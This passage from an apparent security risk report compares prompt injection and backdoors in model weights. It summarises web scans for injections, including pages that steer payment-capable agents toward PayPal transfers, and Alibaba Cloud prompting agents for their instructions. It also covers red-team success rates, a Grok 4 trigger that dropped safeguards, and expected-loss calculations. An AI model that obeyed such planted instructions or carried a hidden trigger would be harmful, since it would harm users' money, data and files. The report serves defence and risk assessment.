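Researchers can look for prompt injection attempts directly instead of waiting for victims to come forward. In April 2026, Google published a search of Common Crawl, covering monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. Software first picked out pages with phrases that often appear in injections. A Gemini model then judged whether the text belonged on the page, and people checked the results. These later steps were essential because most of the pages the software picked out were articles about prompt injection.

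Many of the real injections were harmless. Some told AI assistants to change their tone as a joke, others asked them to recommend the site owner's business, and one sent them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were crude, and several looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw little use of the more effective data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

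The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would triple in a year:

1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0

However, Google published the 32% rise without the number of pages, and if that number is small, a few people could have caused the rise.

Forcepoint, a security company, found more determined attempts. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a page containing a complete PayPal transaction, with step-by-step instructions for any agent that could make payments. Instructions on another page were meant to direct an agent's payments to a donation link. A third injection appeared on many sites and may have been a test of which AI systems were vulnerable. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same wording on several domains, which suggests the people behind the pages share tools.

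*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) similarly reports confirmed injections on thousands of pages, most of them from a fairly small set of templates. The number of pages therefore overstates how many people know how to write an injection, but templates also let people who don't know how use somebody else's. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

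Web scans count attempted attacks, which succeed only if an agent with the right permissions reads the page and follows the instructions on it. The scans also miss the places where a targeted attack is most likely, since an attacker with a particular company in mind has little reason to put the instructions on a public page. Common Crawl doesn't cover email, private documents or most social media, and the attack on a production assistant that Haryati and Zychlinski cite arrived by email.

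At least one company has admitted to prompt injection against AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud business sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as part of its measures against abuse and said it would stop. The admission confirms that a large company did this to agents in real use, but not how many of them complied. Organisations may therefore have to count their own suppliers among likely attackers.

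### Success rates in tests

Tests measure how often an attack works once somebody tries it. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes automated attackers that the company uses against its own products. One adds random tokens to a planted instruction and keeps those that make success more probable. Another is a version of TAP, the black-box method that Hofer and colleagues used. The first attacker can read the model's probabilities, which customers rarely can. A product that resists it should also resist most outsiders who use the same method without those probabilities.

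People are often more inventive than automated attackers. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan in 2025, contestants made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts against 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded:

60,000 / 1,800,000 ≈ 3.3%

A rate of 3.3% gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would succeed at least once about 97% of the time:

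1 − 0.967¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97

The agents ran on models from early 2025, so the exact rate is weak evidence about current products. Hofer and colleagues more recently found a rate of the same order, 5%, against GPT-5, although they used an automated attacker and different tasks.

Newer products still have weaknesses. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One attack targeted Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, and another poisoned an agent's memory. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem anyone can "solve" and move on from.

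The competition's 3.3% is a share of all attempts, while the 98.8% for the Lazarus backdoor covers only sessions in which the victim had already installed the edited model and the trigger had already appeared. The two figures therefore don't show that backdoors are thirty times as dangerous. A fair comparison would include uploads that nobody downloaded and installed models whose trigger never appeared, and no experiment has measured those.

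A red team that only writes prompts also can't find out how a system would handle a malicious model. *Lazare, veni foras* recommends testing agent platforms with deliberately backdoored models as well. Such a test would show whether anyone in the organisation would notice an attack of this kind, but not how often these attacks happen.

### What expert lists measure

OWASP, a non-profit whose rankings of software risks many organisations use to set priorities, put prompt injection first in its 2025 top ten for language-model applications. Supply-chain weaknesses came third, and data and model poisoning came fourth.

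Those positions largely reflect what OWASP's contributors think is important, which includes how bad an attack would be as well as how often it happens, so they don't measure frequency alone. The supply-chain entry also covers both ordinary software packages and tampered models, and would include both the Miasma packages and a Lazarus checkpoint. Its third place is therefore mostly evidence that supply chains are a problem, and doesn't show that anyone is attacking weights.

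MITRE ATLAS describes attack techniques without ranking them and illustrates them with case studies, some of which are exercises, like the one with the Hugging Face account. It is a good place to check whether anyone has carried out a technique outside a simulation. But a technique with five case studies isn't necessarily more common than one with a single case study, because researchers tend to write about new attacks.

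### An accidental backdoor in Grok 4

The nearest thing to a confirmed backdoor in a production model was apparently an accident. Banerjee, who works on AI security at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes it in an essay on tampering with AI systems. The company xAI trained Grok 4 on posts from the social network X, including a great deal of material by a well-known researcher who publishes prompts for defeating models' safeguards. Typing a short tag based on the researcher's online name was then enough to make Grok 4 drop its safeguards. Banerjee knows of no evidence that the researcher intended this.

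Grok can look up posts on X while it answers, so search is another possible explanation, as it is for the chatbots that repeated the Pravda network's claims. If Banerjee is right about the cause, a frontier model learned both a trigger and a harmful response to it from public posts, and the developer's filtering and safety training removed neither.

People found this backdoor because its trigger was a famous name that many of them were likely to try. With an obscure trigger, Grok 4 would have behaved the same on every ordinary test, and the episode would not be on record.

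### Why few known cases prove little

Kobie reported in November 2026 that Microsoft had not seen the Lazarus technique in use, and Banerjee knows of no successful attack on pretraining data that gave a model a systematic political bias. It is tempting to conclude that attacks on weights hardly ever happen. That depends on how many of them would have become known. If N attacks have taken place, the victim notices each with probability d, and a noticed attack becomes public with probability r, then the expected number of known cases is:

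K = N × d × r

If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none is about e⁻ᴷ, which falls to 5% when K is 3. Suppose half of all attacks of some kind become public, so that d × r is 0.5. If none become public, it is unlikely that more than six happened (3 / 0.5). If only one attack in 200 becomes public, as many as 600 could have happened without any becoming public (3 / 0.005). Nobody knows the true value of d × r for backdoors, but there are good reasons to think it is low.

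One is that the evidence disappears. Miasma's files stayed in the projects' history, where investigators could read them. When a backdoored agent runs a harmful command, the log shows a normal conversation followed by a strange decision, and models sometimes make strange decisions without a backdoor. An investigator would probably suspect a mistake or a prompt injection first. By the time anyone suspected the weights, the operator might have replaced the model with a newer one.

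The kinds of evidence in this table are therefore much better at finding one attack than the other.

| Evidence | Prompt injection | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' investigations | Can find it if the logs keep everything the agent read | Would find it only if someone suspected the model and had kept the checkpoint |
| Scans of public web pages | Find attempts, but not those in email or private files | Cannot find it |
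| Malware scans of model hubs | Cannot find it | Find hostile code, but not learned behaviour |
| Red-team tests | Find weaknesses that an attacker could use | Find it only if a test happens to include the trigger |
| Planted passwords and keys | Reveal a theft, but not necessarily how it happened | The same |

Victims and attackers also have reasons to keep attacks secret. Banerjee compares attacks on models with sabotage by governments, where the public knows of only a few operations. The best known is Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian centrifuges by changing how they ran while showing their operators normal readings. The most successful sabotage may never become public, because the victim doesn't know about it or doesn't want to admit it. A government that had planted a backdoor in a widely used coding model would have good reason to save it for an important occasion.

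### Why attackers may not bother

The case for believing the low numbers is that attackers who had a choice used conventional methods. Whoever uploaded the fake OpenAI model could have given altered weights to a huge audience, but chose software that steals passwords from anyone who runs it, without waiting for a trigger. Miasma's operators had access to accounts at more than 100 organisations and used it to collect more credentials. The thieves at Binance were patient enough to spend five months on a single target, but they still relied on fake interviews and malware.

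Those choices make sense because a backdoor works only if somebody installs the model and gives it useful permissions, and the trigger then appears in its input. The attacker may never find out which of these steps failed. Someone who plants a prompt injection can change the wording and try again the same day. Google likewise expects attackers to weigh costs against benefits. It says there have been few serious injections so far partly because compromised AI systems often couldn't reliably carry out the attacker's instructions.

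Private prompts are also much easier to read where a provider stores them than to reconstruct from a model's probabilities or activations. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, tested this between July and November 2026 by sending popular AI services about two million prompts, each containing unique web addresses and fake credentials. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that outsiders later visited the addresses and tried the credentials. Dragos attributed this to break-ins at providers, companies on inference marketplaces that read customers' prompts without permission, and poor data handling, none of which involves inverting a model.

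The Dragos test also weakens the argument that a lack of reported attacks means nothing, because it detected thefts without relying on victims to report them. A planted credential would also detect theft through a backdoor, since the criminal has to use what was stolen. If thieves were making money from backdoored models on a large scale, somebody would probably have traced a loss back to one by now.

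Some model-layer attacks happen at scale, and they are the ones that need little access. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 needed only accounts, and the Pravda network needs only websites. This is consistent with attackers avoiding weight poisoning because the access it requires is harder to get, not because they haven't thought of attacking models.

The argument from cost is convincing for criminals who want money and will take it from anyone. It is much less convincing for an intelligence service, or for an employee with write access to the weights. They may value a backdoor that stays hidden for a year far more than an injection that a filter blocks tomorrow, and the employee can install the backdoor themselves. Their successes are also the least likely to become public. A company that makes an ordinary consumer product can reasonably give weight poisoning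 a low probability, but a defence contractor has little evidence either way.

Planting a backdoor used to take expertise, but the agents in the study by Dabholkar and colleagues did it for less than $30. Google says attackers also once regarded prompt injection as exotic and difficult, but it now expects more attempts and more skilful ones because agents have become capable enough to be worth attacking. Weight poisoning could become more common in the same way, especially if filters make prompt injection less rewarding.

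Better evidence is within reach. If a hub chose 3,000 of its popular checkpoints at random and examined them with the Lazarus detector, which catches about 91% of such edits, then finding none would put the true share below roughly one in 900:

3 / (3,000 × 0.914) ≈ 0.0011

At the measured error rate, the hub would have to investigate about 290 false alarms by hand before it could report that number. The result would also cover only the edits the detector was built to find, so backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning would need a different survey.

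## Ranking the attacks for a given deployment

Knowing how often an attack happens isn't enough to rank it. A common attack may do little harm each time, while one that nobody has yet seen could ruin a company. An assessor can put the two on one scale by estimating what each would cost in an average year. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025), a framework for judging investments in AI, describes the usual method, which multiplies the loss from one event by the number of events expected in a year. Adding up all the attacks gives:

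expected yearly loss = Σᵢ pᵢ × Lᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that attack i succeeds during the year, and Lᵢ is the loss if it does. For an attack that can succeed several times a year, pᵢ is the expected number of successes. A 10% chance of losing $200,000 counts as $20,000 a year, the same as two certain losses of $10,000.

Before estimating anything, the assessor should use the access table near the start of this report to rule out every attack that requires access an attacker wouldn't have. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count exposure as part of risk, alongside likelihood and impact, and an attack that nobody has the access to carry out has no exposure. The assessor has to redo the list for each product, even if several products use the same model. *CENTRY* (2026), which models AI risk over time, defines that risk as expected harm and notes that it can change with the data, the model or the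 deployment.

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a widely used method, helps with both halves of the formula. In the FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025), the frequency of losses depends on how often attackers try and how susceptible the target is. Laboratory experiments measure only susceptibility. FAIR also separates direct loss from secondary loss. *MAGIC* (2022), a method for estimating the likelihood of cyber incidents, explains secondary loss as the cost of other people's reactions. For model inversion, most of the loss may be secondary. The *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) notes that inversion is technically a privacy breach but that its costs are fines and damage to the company's reputation.

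### Why the formula works poorly for model-layer attacks

The probabilities are the least reliable inputs to the expected-loss formula. Suppose an assessor thinks the yearly chance of installing a backdoored checkpoint is either 0.01% or 2%, and can't say which is more likely. The correct number to use is the average, about 1%. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 0.14%, would understate the expected loss sevenfold, because when a range is this wide, nearly all the expected loss comes from its upper end.

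A bad checkpoint can also harm every user at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers, each of whom would lose $10,000 in a successful attack. If each customer has a separate 1% chance per year of falling victim to a prompt injection, their combined losses will be roughly $100,000 every year. If there is instead a 1% chance per year that a backdoor in the shared model affects all of them, the expected yearly loss is still $100,000, but they would lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 million in the other.

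*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) recommends two measures of risk beyond the average loss. The 95% value at risk is the loss that the company would exceed in no more than 5% of years. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of years.

| Measure | Separate prompt injections | One shared backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $100,000 | $100,000 |
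| Value at risk (95%) | $150,000 | $0 |
| Expected shortfall (worst 5% of years) | About $170,000 | $2,000,000 |

Value at risk leaves out the backdoor entirely, because the disaster happens less than once in twenty years. ThreatFinderAI, the tool described in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), has a similar problem. Experts give low and high estimates of the loss and of the number of events, and the tool simulates many outcomes. It then reports the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles as the optimistic, expected and pessimistic losses. For an attack with a 1% chance of happening in a year, all three would be zero. The tool also draws a curve of how likely the company is to exceed each size of loss, which is more useful than the percentiles for assessing backdoors.

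Finally, the loss from a backdoor keeps growing until someone replaces the model:

L = F + h × T

F is the one-off cost of investigation and repair, h is the harm per day, and T is the number of days until the replacement. An assessor who assumes the harm lasts only an afternoon will set T far too low.

### Comparing the impact

The harm an attack does depends largely on how many victims it has, how long it persists, how visible it is, how easily the operator can repair it, and which permissions it can use.

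| | Prompt injection | Backdoor in the weights | Recovery of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Whoever's assistant reads the planted text | Potentially everyone who uses the checkpoint | People and companies in the dataset |
| Persistence | Until someone removes the text, or longer if an agent has saved it in its memory | Until the operator replaces the model | Permanent, because nobody can recall a leaked record |
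| Visibility | The text is in the logs, if the operator keeps them | The logs show only a strange action | The queries may look ordinary |
| Ease of repair | Easy to block one source, but the attacker can reword | Easy with a clean checkpoint, expensive without one | Retraining prevents further leaks only |
| Permissions used | The agent's | The agent's | An ordinary account |

A backdoor is usually worse than a prompt injection on the first four counts. They are equal on the fifth, because the harness applies the same permissions whether a planted email or an edited neuron produced the command.

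An assistant's permissions limit how much harm an attack can do through its actions each day, and the attack's persistence determines how many days that harm continues. Suppose a retailer's assistant can issue refunds without approval, up to a total of $2,000 a day. If the retailer notices an injection after three days and a backdoor after thirty, it loses at most $6,000 to the injection and $60,000 to the backdoor. Halving the refund limit would halve both maximum losses. The limit doesn't cover harm done by the assistant's text itself, such as bad medical advice.

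All the frequencies and dollar figures in the next three examples are assumptions that illustrate the method and are not based on incident data. In each table, the low end of the expected loss is the product of the two low estimates, and the high end is the product of the two high estimates. The rankings use the high ends, so they are deliberately pessimistic.

### A customer-service assistant on a closed model

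The retailer's assistant runs on a closed model behind a commercial interface. It can access only the orders of the customer writing to it, and the $2,000 refund limit applies.

Outsiders can't write to the checkpoint or reach the provider's servers, so most weight poisoning, memory tampering and steering attacks aren't feasible. There is still a small chance that the provider supplies a compromised model. Customers see only text, so they can't carry out attacks that need probabilities. The retailer has never fine-tuned the model, so its records aren't in the weights. Somebody might copy the model's abilities, but the provider would bear that loss.

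| Attack | Successes per year | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection that obtains refunds | 0.5 to 5 | $2,000 to $20,000 | $1,000 to $100,000 |
| Theft of the system prompt | 0.2 to 1 | $500 to $5,000 | $100 to $5,000 |
| Compromised model from the provider | 0.0001 to 0.005 | $20,000 to $200,000 | $2 to $1,000 |

The loss estimates are based on the assumption that the retailer stops an injection within one to ten days and a compromised model within ten to a hundred days. Prompt injection ranks first by a wide margin. A different refund limit would not change that, since it would affect the first and last rows equally.

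This order depends on the retailer never having trained the model on its own data. If it had fine-tuned the model on support tickets, an outsider with an ordinary account might recover customers' details. With 0.01 to 0.2 successful attacks a year and a loss of $100,000 to $1 million per success, the expected loss would be $1,000 to $200,000 a year, and a model-layer attack would rank first.

### A coding agent on a community fine-tune

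A software firm has 20 developers who share a coding agent. The agent can run any command on their machines and read their credentials. Its model is a fine-tune that a stranger publishes on a model hub and updates every month, and the firm always installs the newest version.

Theft of the weights doesn't matter, since anyone can download them. None of the firm's data was in the training set, so attacks that recover training data can't expose it. Rowhammer isn't a concern because the firm owns its graphics cards and nobody else runs programs on them. A backdoor could have entered through the original developer's data, the fine-tuner's data or the finished file, but the firm's loss would be the same in each case, so one row covers all three.

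| Attack | Successes per year | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages or project settings | 0.02 to 0.3 | $100,000 to $1,000,000 | $2,000 to $300,000 |
| Prompt injection | 0.05 to 1 | $20,000 to $200,000 | $1,000 to $200,000 |
| Backdoored checkpoint or chat template | 0.001 to 0.06 | $100,000 to $2,000,000 | $100 to $120,000 |

The first row is ordinary malware of the kind the Miasma worm spread, and it would threaten these developers even if they stopped using the agent. The backdoor has a higher loss per success than an injection because it reaches all 20 developers, while an injection typically reaches one developer's session.

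The three ranges overlap so much that they only weakly support this order. The order would change if the agent worked only on the firm's own code and never read web pages, bug reports or other outside text. If that cut the number of successful injections to a tenth, their expected loss would be at most $20,000, well below the backdoor's $120,000. The malware would still rank first because it doesn't need the model to read anything.

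### A company that trains its own model

The third company trains a model on web text, licensed material and its business customers' documents, and sells access to it. The interface returns only text and doesn't accept a logit bias, so the known ways of extracting the last layer don't apply. Rowhammer doesn't apply either, because the company uses data-centre GPUs and doesn't share them. An intruder could alter the model in a server's memory, but the checkpoint row already covers intruders.

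| Attack | Successes per year | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation through customer accounts | 0.2 to 2 | $50,000 to $1 million | $10,000 to $2 million |
| Recovery of private training documents | 0.02 to 0.3 | $200,000 to $5 million | $4,000 to $1.5 million |
| Theft of the checkpoint, or tampering with it | 0.005 to 0.05 | $1 million to $20 million | $5,000 to $1 million |
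| Backdoor through poisoned web text | 0.0001 to 0.01 | $1 million to $50 million | $100 to $500,000 |
| Prompt injection against the company's own assistant | 0.5 to 3 | $10,000 to $100,000 | $5,000 to $300,000 |

In this deployment, the model-layer attacks are the top four because the company owns the data and weights they target. An attacker needs only an account to carry out the top two.

Poisoned web text has by far the widest range, a factor of 5,000 from bottom to top. Increasing the upper estimate of its probability from 1% to 5% would raise its expected loss to $2.5 million and move it from fourth place to first. Nobody has the evidence to rule out either probability. A company that couldn't survive a $50 million loss might reasonably rank this attack first regardless of the average.

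### How published assessments rank the same attacks

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, assessed a hypothetical medical assistant. They rated the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two. They gave prompt injection a likelihood of 4 because it requires only an account and no medical knowledge. They gave model tampering a 2 or 3. Poisoning the model would require access to the training data, a scheduled round of retraining and weak filtering, all at once. A dangerous misdiagnosis, which an attacker could cause most easily through prompt injection, scored 4 × 5 = 20.

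Their order and their warning about it both match the first example above. They note that if the operator hardened the prompt interface, a less likely route such as poisoning could become the main one, as happens to the coding agent when it stops reading outside text. But a scale from 1 to 5 understates the differences in likelihood. The two likelihood scores differ by a factor of at most two, whereas the frequencies in the retailer's table differ by a factor of at least 100.

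Another study of the same assistant, Nagaraja and Bahsi's *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), produced a tie. It used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS multiplies four factors, for the attacker's distance from the target, the complexity of the attack, the privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something. For both prompt injection and model tampering the result was:

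exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

score = 3.89 + 3.60, which rounds up to 7.5

The scores are equal because the study rated each step by a comparable published software flaw and assumed no defences. A flaw that lets a stranger replace a model file over the network is as easy to exploit as one that lets a stranger insert a prompt, though the two may not be equally common. Nagaraja and Bahsi caution that equal scores don't mean equal risks in practice.

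In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) rated dozens of attacks with both CVSS and the OWASP Risk Rating, which scores likelihood and impact from 0 to 9 each, so their product is at most 81.

| Attack | CVSS (out of 10) | OWASP likelihood × impact (out of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Running code on the system through a prompt | 8.3 | 60.8 |
| Instructing a model to ignore its safeguards | 7.6 | 20.7 |
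| Poisoning a model's weights | 5.9 | 38.8 |
| Removing safeguards by flipping bits | 4.4 | 21.0 |
| Poisoning training data | 4.2 | 32.2 |

Both methods rank code execution through a prompt first, but the rest of their rankings differ. A plain jailbreak is well ahead of weight poisoning under CVSS but well behind it under the other method, which rates the jailbreak's impact much lower. Moia and colleagues assume that the target already meets the conditions for each attack, so neither column includes the chance that an attacker gets write access to the weights. They also warn that the scores reflect their own judgement.

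Risk models that estimate losses in dollars can look more precise than they are. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) simulates a data-poisoning scenario a thousand times and estimates an expected yearly loss of $55,884. A typical event costs about $4,000 in lost productivity, with an 80% chance of another $8,000 in fines and judgments, for an average of $10,400. That total implies about five successful poisonings a year, far more than any public evidence suggests for a language model. The paper's figure for a bad year, $81,589, also excludes the worst tenth of simulated outcomes, where a disastrous checkpoint would fall.

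### Common mistakes

Treating a laboratory success rate as a yearly probability is the easiest mistake to make. Take the Lazarus edit that worked 98.8% of the time once the trigger appeared. Suppose a firm has a 0.1% chance of installing such a checkpoint this year and, if it does, a 20% chance of meeting the trigger. Then the probability for the year is:

0.001 × 0.2 × 0.988 ≈ 0.0002, or 0.02%

With prompt injection, the same mistake makes the risk look too small, because attackers can keep trying.

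Incident counts can also mislead by making a well-defended risk look small. Prompt injection is still first in the new edition of OWASP's top ten, published in August (OWASP, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), it would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says the count is low because teams already work hard to stop prompt injection. If that is right, an organisation that cut its defences because it had seen few injections would soon see more.

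Assessors often check a model once and forget that it changes. The 6% upper estimate for the coding agent comes from a 0.5% chance that any one monthly version is bad:

1 − 0.995¹² ≈ 5.8%

Considering only the first download would have given an estimate of 0.5%. If the firm also used two adapters from other publishers, each with the same monthly risk, the chance would rise to about 16.5% (1 − 0.995³⁶). These calculations treat each update as an independent risk, which fits stolen accounts better than dishonest publishers.

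It is also easy to count one attack several times. If an attacker uses a backdoored checkpoint to steal a $100,000 credential, a risk register could list the loss under supply-chain failure, model poisoning and data theft, for a total of $300,000. Overlapping categories on popular lists encourage this. The new OWASP edition ranks supply-chain risks fourth and data and model poisoning fifth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and a tampered checkpoint fits both. Nagaraja and Bahsi avoid the problem by recording the impact only once, at the attacker's final goal, however many steps lead there.

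The most expensive mistake may be to buy weight scanning while leaving agents with broad permissions. The upper estimates for the coding agent are $200,000 for prompt injection and $120,000 for the backdoor. Suppose that moving the agent into a sandbox without credentials would cut the loss from each successful attack by 80%. The remaining 20% would come from harm a sandbox can't stop, such as flaws written into the code. Suppose also, generously, that a scanner could catch 90% of backdoors.

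sandbox: 0.8 × ($200,000 + $120,000) = $256,000 saved a year

scanner: 0.9 × $120,000 = $108,000 saved a year

Even a perfect scanner would save only $120,000. Once the sandbox was in place, the backdoor's expected loss would be $24,000, and the scanner would save $21,600 of it. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this kind of overlap "double-paying". In their scoring, making it harder to reach the medical assistant's prompts cut exploitability from 3.89 to 1.62. Adding human approval, the most expensive control they considered, did not lower it further. They would still use approval for the most dangerous actions, in case the other controls fail.
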